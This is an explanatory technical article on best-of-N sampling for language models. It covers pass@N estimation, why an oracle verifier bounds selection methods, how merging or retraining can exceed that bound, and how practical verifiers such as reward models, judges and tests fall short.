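# Best-of-N selection with a perfect verifier: what it measures, which methods it bounds, and how trained systems can exceed it

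## What does a perfect verifier measure, and which methods does its score bound?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A user asks the model the same question N times, and some procedure picks one of the N answers to return. This helps because the model draws each word or word fragment at random, according to probabilities it assigns, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers, one right and one wrong. Researchers apply the method to mathematics, programming and translation, and it is among the simplest ways to spend more computation on answering instead of on training.

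The generator is the language model that writes the answers. It is frozen if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same throughout a comparison. Sampling means drawing one answer from the generator, and the N answers to one question form the candidate pool. The ground truth is the correct answer, or a check that settles whether an answer is correct. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts candidates, such as a reward model (a network trained to predict how good an answer is), a second language model acting as judge, a set of tests for a program, or a vote among the candidates.

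*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) formally defines best-of-N selection. For a question x, the method draws candidates y₁ to y_N from the generator and returns the one with the highest verifier score r(x, y). The paper distinguishes r from the true reward R(x, y), because r is usually only a model's prediction of R. A perfect verifier, which many papers call an oracle verifier, is the special case where r equals R. It has access to the ground truth, and it never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Practical verifiers lack the ground truth, and how far they fall short of a perfect verifier varies considerably with the task.

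The perfect verifier is therefore useful mostly as a point of comparison. *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a theoretical tool that sets an upper bound for practical verifiers. In the same paper, a model retrained several times on its own selected answers scored above that bound. Whether this result is surprising depends on which methods the bound covers.

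### Solve rates and pass@N

The solve rate p of a question is the probability that one sample from the generator answers it correctly. The average solve rate over a set of questions is pass@1. If the generator draws N independent samples for a question, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The average of that quantity over the questions is pass@N, which many papers also call coverage:

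pass@N = average over questions of [1 − (1 − p)^N]

Best-of-N with a perfect verifier returns a correct answer exactly when at least one of the N samples is correct, so its accuracy equals pass@N. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, describes pass@N as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best sample.

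Take ten questions of very unequal difficulty. The table gives the chance that a pool of each size contains a correct answer.

| Number of questions | Solve rate p | 4 samples | 16 samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.997 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.560 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 0.46 | 0.665 | 0.811 | 0.9 |

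Pass@1 is 0.46, pass@4 is about 0.665 and pass@16 is about 0.811. The score can't exceed 0.9 with any number of samples, because the generator never solves the tenth question. Most of the gain between one sample and four comes from the three questions at 0.3. With sixteen samples those three are almost always solved, so nearly all the remaining gain comes from the two at 0.05.

The formula applies to each question separately, and the results are then averaged. Averaging the solve rates first is a common mistake that overestimates the score. Here the mean rate of 0.46 would give 1 − 0.54⁴ = 0.915 for four samples, which is 25 points too high and above the 0.9 that unlimited sampling would reach. The function 1 − (1 − p)^N is concave in p, so its average over unequal questions is lower than its value at the average p. The gap is widest when a set mixes easy questions with near-hopeless ones.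 *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from real data, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from MATH, a collection of competition problems, 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates of the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

Individual solve rates are often more informative than any average of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) sorts questions by the frozen model's solve rate. Questions above 0.6 are "solved-easy", and those from 0.1 to 0.6 are "reachable". Questions below 0.1 are "boundary" if 256 samples would give more than a 40% chance of at least one correct answer, and "out of reach" otherwise, which puts the dividing line at a solve rate of about 0.002. Of the ten questions above, four are solved-easy,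 three are reachable, two are boundary and one is out of reach.

### Estimating pass@N from samples

Nobody observes p directly. An experimenter draws n samples for a question, with n at least as large as N, and counts the c correct ones. The tempting next step is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. It comes out too low on average: the failure term (1 − p)^N is convex in p, so random error in the estimated solve rate inflates it. They use this estimator instead:

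1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a. The fraction is the share of all possible pools of N samples, drawn from the n samples, that contain only wrong answers. One minus the fraction is the share with at least one right answer. If two of ten samples are correct, 70 of the 210 possible pools of four miss both, so the estimate is 1 − 70/210 = 0.667. The shortcut would have given 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590. When fewer than N samples are wrong, every pool includes a correct one and the estimate is 1.

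*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) proves that the estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average. Any N of the n independent samples are also N independent samples, so each pool of N contains a correct answer with exactly the probability being estimated. Averaging over all the pools reduces noise without changing the expectation. The paper also shows that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than N. One way to see why is that the expected value of anything computed from n right-or-wrong results is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas 1 − (1 − p)^N has degree N. A pass@16 figure from eight samples per question is therefore an extrapolation, and it requires an assumption about how the solve rates are distributed.

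### The bound

For a given question, a selector returns one answer from a pool of N candidates. If that answer is correct, the pool contains a correct answer, so a perfect verifier would also have succeeded on that pool. Averaged over questions and pools, the selector's accuracy is therefore at most the perfect verifier's, which is pass@N.

This proof does not depend on how the selector works or how much computation it uses. It also does not require the samples to be independent, which matters only when computing pass@N from solve rates. The perfect verifier attains the bound, so pass@N is the maximum for selection on those pools. The bound applies to reward models that rank candidates, language-model judges, majority votes, knockout tournaments between pairs of answers, filters that run test cases, and blind random picks.

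The argument also applies to tasks graded on a scale, where the analogue of pass@N is the expected best score among N samples. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this best-of-k and notes that it equals pass@k when the only possible scores are 0 and 1. The estimator generalises too. Walder and Karkhanis sort the n scores from lowest to highest and weight the i-th score by C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N), the share of pools of N in which that score is the best. For scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and pools of two, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the expected best score is 0.733. The best sample can also be the one closest to a target. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry to a shared task on predicting how human annotators disagree, the oracle picks whichever of N predicted label distributions is nearest to the human one. The paper treats this oracle as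 an analytical tool rather than a practical method, because a user would not have the human labels.

### Four premises, and the methods that break them

The proof assumes that the method outputs one of the N samples in the pool, that the perfect verifier selects from the same N samples, that the generator is frozen, and that both outputs are scored against the same ground truth. A method that violates any of these assumptions can score above pass@N without contradicting the proof.

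Merging is the simplest way to produce an answer outside the candidate pool. For example, averaging the numerical answers 3 and 5 gives 4, which was not a candidate. *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D’souza et al., 2025) describes a method in which a language model reads all the candidates and writes a new answer from their better parts. Its translation experiment drew five candidates from the model Command A and compared the merged translation with perfect selection, meaning the candidate that scored highest against a reference translation. The merged translation scored higher on the XCometXL quality metric in three of ten languages (German, Russian and Chinese), with a lead of 0.8 points in Chinese. A long translation can contain both good and clumsy sentences, so merging can combine the good parts of different candidates. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes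 an aggregator trained to adopt a correct candidate when there is one and otherwise to assemble a correct solution that was not in the set.

Revision also breaks the premise. Hu (2026) points out in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* that researchers use "critic" for quite different things. The bound applies to a critic that judges candidates or chooses among them, but not to one that rewrites an answer, because the gain from rewriting depends on generating something new as well as on spotting the fault. The distinction also holds for pairs of models. According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), a perfect selector between two models' answers gains, over the first model, exactly the share of questions that the second gets right and the first gets wrong. A method that combines the two models can exceed that gain only by correctly answering questions that both got wrong.

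The premise about equal samples is easier to break by accident, because any method that writes a new answer also takes an extra sample. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, measured how much this matters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model read four candidate solutions to problems from two mathematics competitions, then wrote its own answer. When all four candidates were wrong, the model scored 15.5%, while a perfect selector scores zero by definition. The same model scored 27.7% when given only the problem, so the wrong candidates did harm on balance, and a fresh attempt was enough to account for beating the selector. The sample is small, since only about 20 of the 55 problems with all-wrong pools separated the two conditions, but the control is the right one to ask for. A model can still gain from combining wrong candidates. In a constructed task where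 two wrong candidates each supplied one half of a sum, the model scored 76.7% with the candidates and 0% without them. In the ten-question example, a method that reads four candidates and writes a fifth answer should be compared with pass@5, which is 0.695, rather than pass@4, which is 0.665.

"The same samples" also means samples drawn under the same settings, because a pass@N score depends on the generator's prompt and sampling settings. For example, temperature controls how far sampling strays from the most likely words, and Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, where more varied samples help. The inequality is certain only when both methods select from the same pool. If two teams draw separate pools from one model, a very good selector on a lucky pool can score slightly higher than a perfect verifier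 on an unlucky one.

The proof assumes a frozen generator, and retraining violates that assumption because changing the weights changes the solve rates. The proof only compares answers within a pool, so it implies nothing about what a different model will write, even one that began as a copy of the first.

Best-of-N and the method compared with it must be scored with the same answer key and the same rule for extracting answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% coverage on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, because the key contained a wrong answer. A method scored against a corrected key would have an advantage unrelated to its ability. The same candidate must also get the same result each time it is tried. A robot's action may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the action that did best was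 partly lucky. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), picking the candidate with the best realised outcome appeared to raise the success rate by 10.2 points. A selector that saw three outcomes for each candidate and was then scored on a fresh one gained 0.9 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

### Failures of generation and failures of selection

Researchers report pass@N next to a practical selector's accuracy because the pair shows where errors come from. Iyengar writes the accuracy of a selector as a product:

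accuracy = P(the pool contains a correct answer) × P(the selector picks a correct answer, given that there is one)

The first factor, coverage, depends on the generator. The second depends on the selector and on the fraction of candidates in the pool that are correct. In the ten-question example, picking one of four candidates at random gives an accuracy of 0.46, the same as a single sample. Dividing this by the coverage of 0.665 gives 0.69. A selector with no information therefore picks a correct answer 69% of the time when one is present, because many pools for the easy questions contain only correct answers.

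Headroom recovered corrects for this by putting the blind pick at zero and the perfect verifier at one:

headroom recovered = (selector's accuracy − pass@1) / (pass@N − pass@1)

A selector with accuracy 0.60 on the example at N = 4 recovers 0.14 of the 0.205 gap between pass@1 and pass@4, or 68%. This percentage is negative if the selector does worse than a random pick, and undefined when pass@N equals pass@1. It also depends heavily on N: if N grew to 16 and the selector's accuracy stayed at 0.60, it would recover only 40% of the gap.

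Negative values occur because a selector can replace right answers with wrong ones as well as correct wrong ones. Hu separates these effects by treating the first sample as the default answer. A question is recoverable if the default is wrong and another candidate is right. If the default is already right, the selector can't improve the result but can make it worse. In the example, the recoverable share at N = 4 is 0.205. A selector that fixes 80% of those questions and spoils 5% of the answers that were already right gains 0.164 − 0.023, or about 14 points, which could account for the 0.60 above. A perfect verifier fixes all the recoverable questions and spoils no right answers.

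*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks scored by hidden tests. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solves 67.0% of the tasks, eight attempts include a working repair for 79.0%, and the paper's selector reaches 76.4%. The selector therefore recovers 9.4 of the 12 points between one attempt and perfect selection, or 78.3%. This percentage is imprecise because the baseline comes from a separate single run. If the true pass@1 were 68%, it would be 76%. Of the tasks that the system still failed, 89% had no working repair among the eight attempts. A better selector could not have solved them, so further progress on those tasks has to come from the generator.

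Researchers can also measure how much selection could help before they build a selector. Hu drew five answers per question from a Qwen3.6 model and measured how much a perfect selector would improve on the first sample. The gain was 11.74 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 3.03 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On GPQA-Diamond, all five answers were identical in 87.54% of the pools, which left little room for any selector to improve the result.

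### Why the bound loses force as N grows

A language model normally gives every possible continuation some probability, however small, so it can produce any finite text, including the correct answer. Brown and colleagues conclude that such a model reaches perfect coverage with unlimited samples. If a model's solve rate on a question is one in ten thousand, it has an even chance of producing a correct answer within about 6,900 samples. With that many samples, the bound still holds but rules out almost nothing.

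Their experiments came close to this regime. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of 128 MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000, so at 10,000 samples the bound rules out solving only two of the problems. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt but covered 57% with 10,000. Few people would conclude from this that the model can do more than half of the mathematics in any useful sense.

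Solve rates of exactly zero, as in the ten-question example, do arise in practice because many sampling schemes discard the least likely continuations. Chen and colleagues, for instance, kept only the most likely 95% of the probability at each step. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that as N grows, pass@N tends to one minus the share of questions with solve rate zero. But a finite experiment cannot distinguish a solve rate of zero from a very small one. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, which is consistent with either. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues doubled their pool from eight to sixteen, coverage rose only from 79.0% to 79.2%, which they treat as a sign of saturation rather than a measurement of the limit.

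Any report that a system "beats the oracle" is therefore incomplete unless it states N. In the example, a trained model that scores 0.70 would be above the perfect verifier at N = 4 but 11 points below it at N = 16.

### When an exact check is available to the user

In most of these experiments, researchers use the perfect verifier as a measuring tool, checking the system's outputs against an answer key that the system doesn't have. This is almost unavoidable for a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer, since a user who had the key would have no reason to sample.

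In formal proof, by contrast, a check exists before anyone knows the answer. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step, and its checker will accept a correct proof that no one has seen before. A system can sample until the checker accepts a proof, so pass@N is the success rate its user gets. The checker guarantees only that the formal statement is proved. If someone mistranslated the original problem into Lean, the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

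Unit tests fall in between. They run automatically, but a faulty program can pass them, so they are a perfect verifier only if success is defined as passing the tests. Brown and colleagues define it that way on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair tasks. With each repository's own test suite as the check, 250 attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct raised the share of solved issues from 15.9% to 56%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues work with the same kind of task but withhold the hidden tests from their selector and use them only for scoring. Their 79.0% is therefore an upper bound on what selection could have achieved, whereas the 56% is what a user who already had the tests would get.

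## How far do practical verifiers fall short of a perfect one?

With an exact check, repeated sampling can make a weak model competitive. In 2024, Brown and colleagues raised the share of SWE-bench Lite issues solved from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250, above the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. On several tasks, coverage c grew with the number of samples k as c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b are constants fitted to the model and task.

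The same paper also tested majority voting and reward models, which select answers without an exact check, on MATH problems. When the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage climbed to 98.44%, but the largest gain from any of these selection methods was less than one percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### How practical verifiers choose, and how each goes wrong

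A majority vote groups the samples by final answer and returns the answer of the largest group. As N grows, each group's share of the samples approaches the probability that the generator gives that answer, so the vote returns the generator's most likely answer. With a solve rate of 0.3 and many samples, the vote succeeds if the wrong answers are scattered over many values and fails if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time. Accuracy therefore levels off at the share of questions whose correct answer is also the most common one. In Iyengar's analysis, that share is near 43% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Voting is also little use for programs or essays, because two correct ones rarely match.

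When the verifier is a reward model, best-of-N returns the candidate it scores highest. Reward models learn from human judgements that are often inconsistent, and they pick up irrelevant preferences, such as one for longer answers. Their scores also depend on which model generated the answer. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same score threshold for both, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

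A language-model judge reads the question and a candidate, then accepts or rejects the candidate, grades it, or compares it with another. Coarse grades produce ties. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school word problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that the rate of ties for the top grade rose from 56% to 93% as the pool grew from two candidates to eight. Pairwise comparisons on the same task kept recovering 77–80% of the headroom.

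Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call and raised accuracy by 4.8 points at 64 samples.

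For programming, a model can write test cases, and the system keeps the candidates that pass. Tests that cover too few inputs let faulty programs through, and a test with a wrong expected output rejects correct ones. The best-known measurements use tests written by people. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) leaves open how far its results apply to tests written by a model.

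### Combining many weak verifiers

If verifiers are unreliable in different ways, a weighted combination could do better than any one of them, but the weights are hard to find without a large set of labelled answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Weaver that estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

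Weaver turns each verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote and discards the least informative verifiers. Let q be the share of candidates that are correct, and let verifier i accept correct answers with probability tᵢ and wrong ones with probability fᵢ. If verifiers i and j err independently once the correctness of the candidate is given, then

P(both accept) = q·tᵢ·tⱼ + (1 − q)·fᵢ·fⱼ

The left side comes from the unlabelled votes, and q comes from labels on about 1% of the questions. Every pair of verifiers gives equations of this kind, and each verifier gives one more, P(i accepts) = q·tᵢ + (1 − q)·fᵢ. With 33 verifiers there are far more equations than unknowns, so Weaver searches for the values of t and f that fit them best. It then uses Bayes' rule to convert the votes on each candidate into a probability that the candidate is correct, and returns the one with the highest probability.

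The main experiment used 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four sets of mathematics, science and general academic questions. The 33 verifiers were open reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 68.4% for a single sample, 72.2% for a majority vote, and 72.7% for the reward model ranked highest on a public leaderboard. An unweighted average of ten leading reward models reached 69.1%, because the poor ones counted as much as the good ones. Weaver reached 87.7%, against 91.9% for a perfect verifier. It closed 82% of the gap between a single sample and a perfect verifier, compared with 16% for the majority vote.

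Those figures need a correction. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the published code and found several errors in the printed tables. On GPQA they obtained 66.4%, where the original table has 72.1%. With that number, Weaver's average falls to 86.2% and the share of headroom it recovers falls to about 76%, which is still far above the vote. However, when Iyengar returned the candidate with the highest Weaver score in the public release, accuracy on GPQA was only about 43%, no better than a single sample. GPQA is therefore the least certain part of the result.

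The independence assumption is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues found that the reward models' scores were strongly correlated even when they analyzed correct and wrong candidates separately. Their method, FUSE, uses no labels and chooses the cut-off for each verifier's votes to reduce this dependence. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, it roughly matches Weaver.

The gap is much wider with a weaker generator. On GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 28.3% with one sample, 47.1% with Weaver selecting the answer, and 95.2% with a perfect verifier. Weaver therefore achieved only 28% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have. However, GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so a hundred samples will often include the right letter by luck, which raises the perfect verifier's score.

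### When the correct answer is rare

Extra samples raise coverage much more than they raise selection accuracy. To find out why, Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, counted how often the correct answer appeared in each pool. Their generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to geometry, answered 441 hard problems and was right in 24.17% of its samples. Their main selector was a weighted vote, in which each candidate's vote grows with a trained verifier's estimate of the probability that the candidate is correct.

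Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 16 raised pass@N from 60.32% to 68.93%, but raised the weighted vote's accuracy only from 37.87% to 37.99%. Replacing the generator with a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@16 by another 2.80 points and the selector's accuracy by 0.58 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The table gives the two learned selectors' accuracy at 16 samples, according to how many of the 16 were correct.

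| Correct samples in the pool | Highest verifier score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.76% | 4.87% |
| 2 | 26.59% | 13.53% |
| 3 or more | 67.66% | 75.63% |

When a larger pool covers a new problem, it usually contains only one or two correct samples, and selection almost always fails on such pools. When only one of sixteen samples was correct, the verifier ranked it first in 14.57% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. But one of the fifteen wrong candidates usually scored higher, and voting makes the correct sample even less likely to be selected because it favours answers that appear often.

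The pattern could partly reflect problem difficulty, since hard problems tend to have fewer correct samples. Yue and Qu checked this with 75 problems whose number of correct samples changed between random seeds. On the same problems, the weighted vote was 24.67 points more accurate when at least three samples were correct than when only one or two were. Runs with more correct samples may also have had better samples overall, so this isn't a clean causal estimate, but differences between problems don't explain the whole effect.

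### The ceiling set by false positives

Some limits on selection remain however many samples the generator draws. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, its false positive rate. The system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, then returns that answer. Each sample is correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). Rejected samples have no effect on the answer, so the accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

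accuracy = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

N doesn't appear in the formula. Drawing more samples raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right. For a question with p = 0.05 and a verifier with t = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.045/0.064, or about 70%, if f = 0.02, and 0.045/0.140, or about 32%, if f = 0.1. With a perfect verifier, f = 0 and accuracy approaches 100% as N grows.

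The odds that an accepted answer is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by t/f. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct when p = 0.5, a verifier needs t/f = 9, so with t = 0.9 it can accept one in ten wrong answers. When p = 0.05, it needs t/f = 171 and can accept only about one in 190 wrong answers. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful on low-p questions, where the verifier also has to be most accurate.

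Stroebl and colleagues gave the first full account of this ceiling for language models. They note that false negatives (correct answers that the verifier rejects) are less of a problem, because the system can sample again. This is strictly true only when f is zero. In the example, where f = 0.02, halving t to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 70% to 54%.

The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger test suites for the same tasks stood in for the ground truth. On HumanEval, each model generated at least 200 programs per task. Programs that passed the original tests were more often faulty when they came from weaker models. For several models, accuracy after unlimited resampling was below what GPT-4o achieved in one attempt. Most of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests, so better tests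 would raise the accuracy that resampling can reach.

"False positive rate" can mean two things here. Stroebl and colleagues compare the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as the generator improves. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that it rises, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is presumably because a strong model's mistakes are closer to a correct program. The first rate can fall while f rises because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. If the weak model solved 10% of tasks and the strong one 87%, and the tests accepted every correct program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 4% of the strong model's.

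Wrong answers can also do harm. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning an accepted answer is worthwhile only when the accuracy of accepted answers exceeds c/(1 + c). The 70% ceiling in the example is high enough for c = 2, which requires 67%, but not for c = 4, which requires 80%. When Stroebl and colleagues included such harm in their analysis of HumanEval results, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free computation, and sometimes zero. Easy tasks yield an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

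### Small budgets hide the difference between verifiers

A user with a fixed budget of N samples doesn't reach the ceiling at once. Iyengar derives the exact accuracy for a system that returns a random accepted candidate and counts it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing. With s = tp + f(1 − p), the chance that one sample is accepted, it is

accuracy with N samples = (tp/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

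For the example with p = 0.05 and t = 0.9, this gives:

| Samples | Perfect verifier | f = 0.02 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.163 | 0.146 |
| 16 | 0.560 | 0.459 | 0.293 |
| 64 | 0.962 | 0.693 | 0.321 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.703 | 0.321 |

The three verifiers are within four points of one another at four samples, but up to 64 points apart at 64 samples. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce accuracy by at most N × f, where N is the number of samples and f is the false-positive rate, compared with a verifier that misses the same correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. With f = 0.001, the loss at fifty samples is at most five points. A trial with only a few samples can therefore make a mediocre verifier look almost perfect.

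At N = 1, an imperfect verifier can only lower the share of tasks solved, because it may reject a correct answer and there is no other answer to select. In Iyengar's data from a 32-billion-parameter software agent, filtering single attempts with a verifier cut the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Most practical verifiers produce a score, so t and f depend on the threshold the user sets. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and the solve rate fully determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above the threshold.

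A small budget corresponds to the end of the curve where the threshold is lenient and accepts nearly every answer, and a large budget to the end where it is so strict that hardly any answer passes. At the strict end, the ratio t/f approaches the curve's slope at the origin, m, and both methods converge to mp / (mp + 1 − p). With m = 45 and p = 0.05, this again gives the 70% from the example.

A verifier's performance at lenient thresholds is almost no help in predicting its performance at strict ones. Dorner and colleagues show that the same results up to a given budget are compatible with accuracy eventually reaching 100% or falling to zero as the budget grows. If stricter thresholds always improve the odds that an accepted answer is correct, accuracy can't fall, but it may still stay at its current level or rise to 100%. In one test on a GSM8K question, two verifiers improved accuracy almost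 equally at first, but their results later diverged. Dorner and colleagues also find that, under mild assumptions, rejection sampling beats best-of-N for the same average number of samples.

### Why more samples can make best-of-N worse

Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring candidate, so its accuracy at large N depends on the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose that, on some question, 30% of samples are correct and score 0.8, 69% are wrong and score 0.5, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95. Best-of-N succeeds when the pool contains at least one correct answer and none of the wrong answers that score 0.95, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N. This probability rises from 0.30 for one sample to 0.73 for four and 0.85 for 16, then falls to 0.53 for 64 and 0.08 for 256.

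The scores in this example are quite informative. A system that returned the first answer scoring at least 0.8 would be right 97% of the time. Accuracy suffers when the system searches a large pool for the highest score, because the search eventually finds a rare answer that the verifier badly misjudges.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the generator's samples, the worst-case loss of best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(Nε²) until it reaches a constant. Majority voting has a different worst case, in which several wrong answers are each more common than the correct one. Weighting the votes by score doesn't remove this worst case, even when the scores are exact.

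Their remedy is to trust the reward model only on answers that the generator gives reasonably often. Best-of-Majority groups the samples by final answer, discards every group whose share of the pool is below a threshold α, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. In the example above, a threshold of 5% would almost always remove the overrated answers from a pool of 256 and leave the correct one. Di and colleagues show that the bound on the method's loss stops growing with N once N is somewhat larger than 1/p. They also show that no method can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof sets α to three quarters of p, but a user doesn't know p, so the experiments use fixed thresholds.

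With 500 samples per MATH-500 problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, best-of-N scored 83.6% and a majority vote 86.4%. Best-of-Majority scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on α, which is at most one percentage point better than the majority vote. On the harder AIME competition problems, Best-of-Majority did better than both other methods at 200 or more samples, while best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose to 2,000.

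The filter prevents the decline, but it can't close the gap to pass@N. It almost always removes a correct answer whose solve rate is well below α, however many samples the generator draws. These answers account for most of the growth in coverage at large N.

### The gap in 2026

In 2026 results that report both a selector's accuracy and pass@N, some selectors nearly close the gap between the two, while others barely narrow it. The table also includes Weaver's corrected 2025 result for comparison. The last column shows how much of the headroom each selector recovers.

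| Source | Generator and task | N | One sample | Selector | Perfect verifier | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, four question sets | 100 | 68.4% | 86.2% | 91.9% | 76% |
| Yue and Qu | Qwen2.5-7B, hard geometry | 16 | 24.2% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 31% |
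| Lee and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 50 | 52.1% | 54.3% | close to 100% | about 5% |

Sunkaraneni and colleagues use model critics to reject poor candidates, then compare the rest in pairs. On the harder levels of MATH, this raised accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, compared with 75.0% for a perfect verifier. Their analysis shows that a weak comparator can still be useful if its comparisons are repeated. If it prefers the correct candidate with probability ½ + σ, the majority vote of r independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²).

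In practice σ can be very small. For a pool of software repairs from the model Qwen3.6-27B, a perfect verifier would have reached 79.2%, almost the same as for GPT-5.4 nano. The comparator's σ was 0.04, and the selector recovered only 24% of the headroom. Giving the comparator access to the code repository raised σ to 0.09 and the recovery to 40% on the same candidates. By the formula, lowering the error bound to 10% would take about 720 independent comparisons per pair at σ = 0.04 and about 140 at σ = 0.09. Repeated calls to one judge are seldom independent, so giving the judge better information usually helps more than adding votes.

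Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult expert questions. Lee and colleagues kept 649 for which Gemini 3 Pro had produced at least one correct response, which is why the perfect verifier's score is close to 100%. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, scored the candidates. Returning the answer with the best average score gave 51.4%, slightly worse than a single sample, and FUSE gave 54.3%. Some of the gap to the perfect verifier comes from lucky guesses that no verifier should be expected to recognise, since 181 of the questions are multiple choice. On 123 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, FUSE and a simple average of the scores both raised an open Qwen model from 53.3% to 63.8%, so combining scores can work on difficult problems when the judges' errors are closer to independent.

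## When does the perfect verifier's score mislead?

Luck accounts for part of the 95.2% that Llama 3.1 8B reached on GPQA with a perfect verifier. Most perfect verifiers compare only the final answer with the key, so a lucky guess counts as much as a correct solution. N uniform random guesses among m possible answers include the right one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)^N. On a four-choice question, 16 guesses include the right letter 99% of the time. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 guesses include the right one about 64% of the time.

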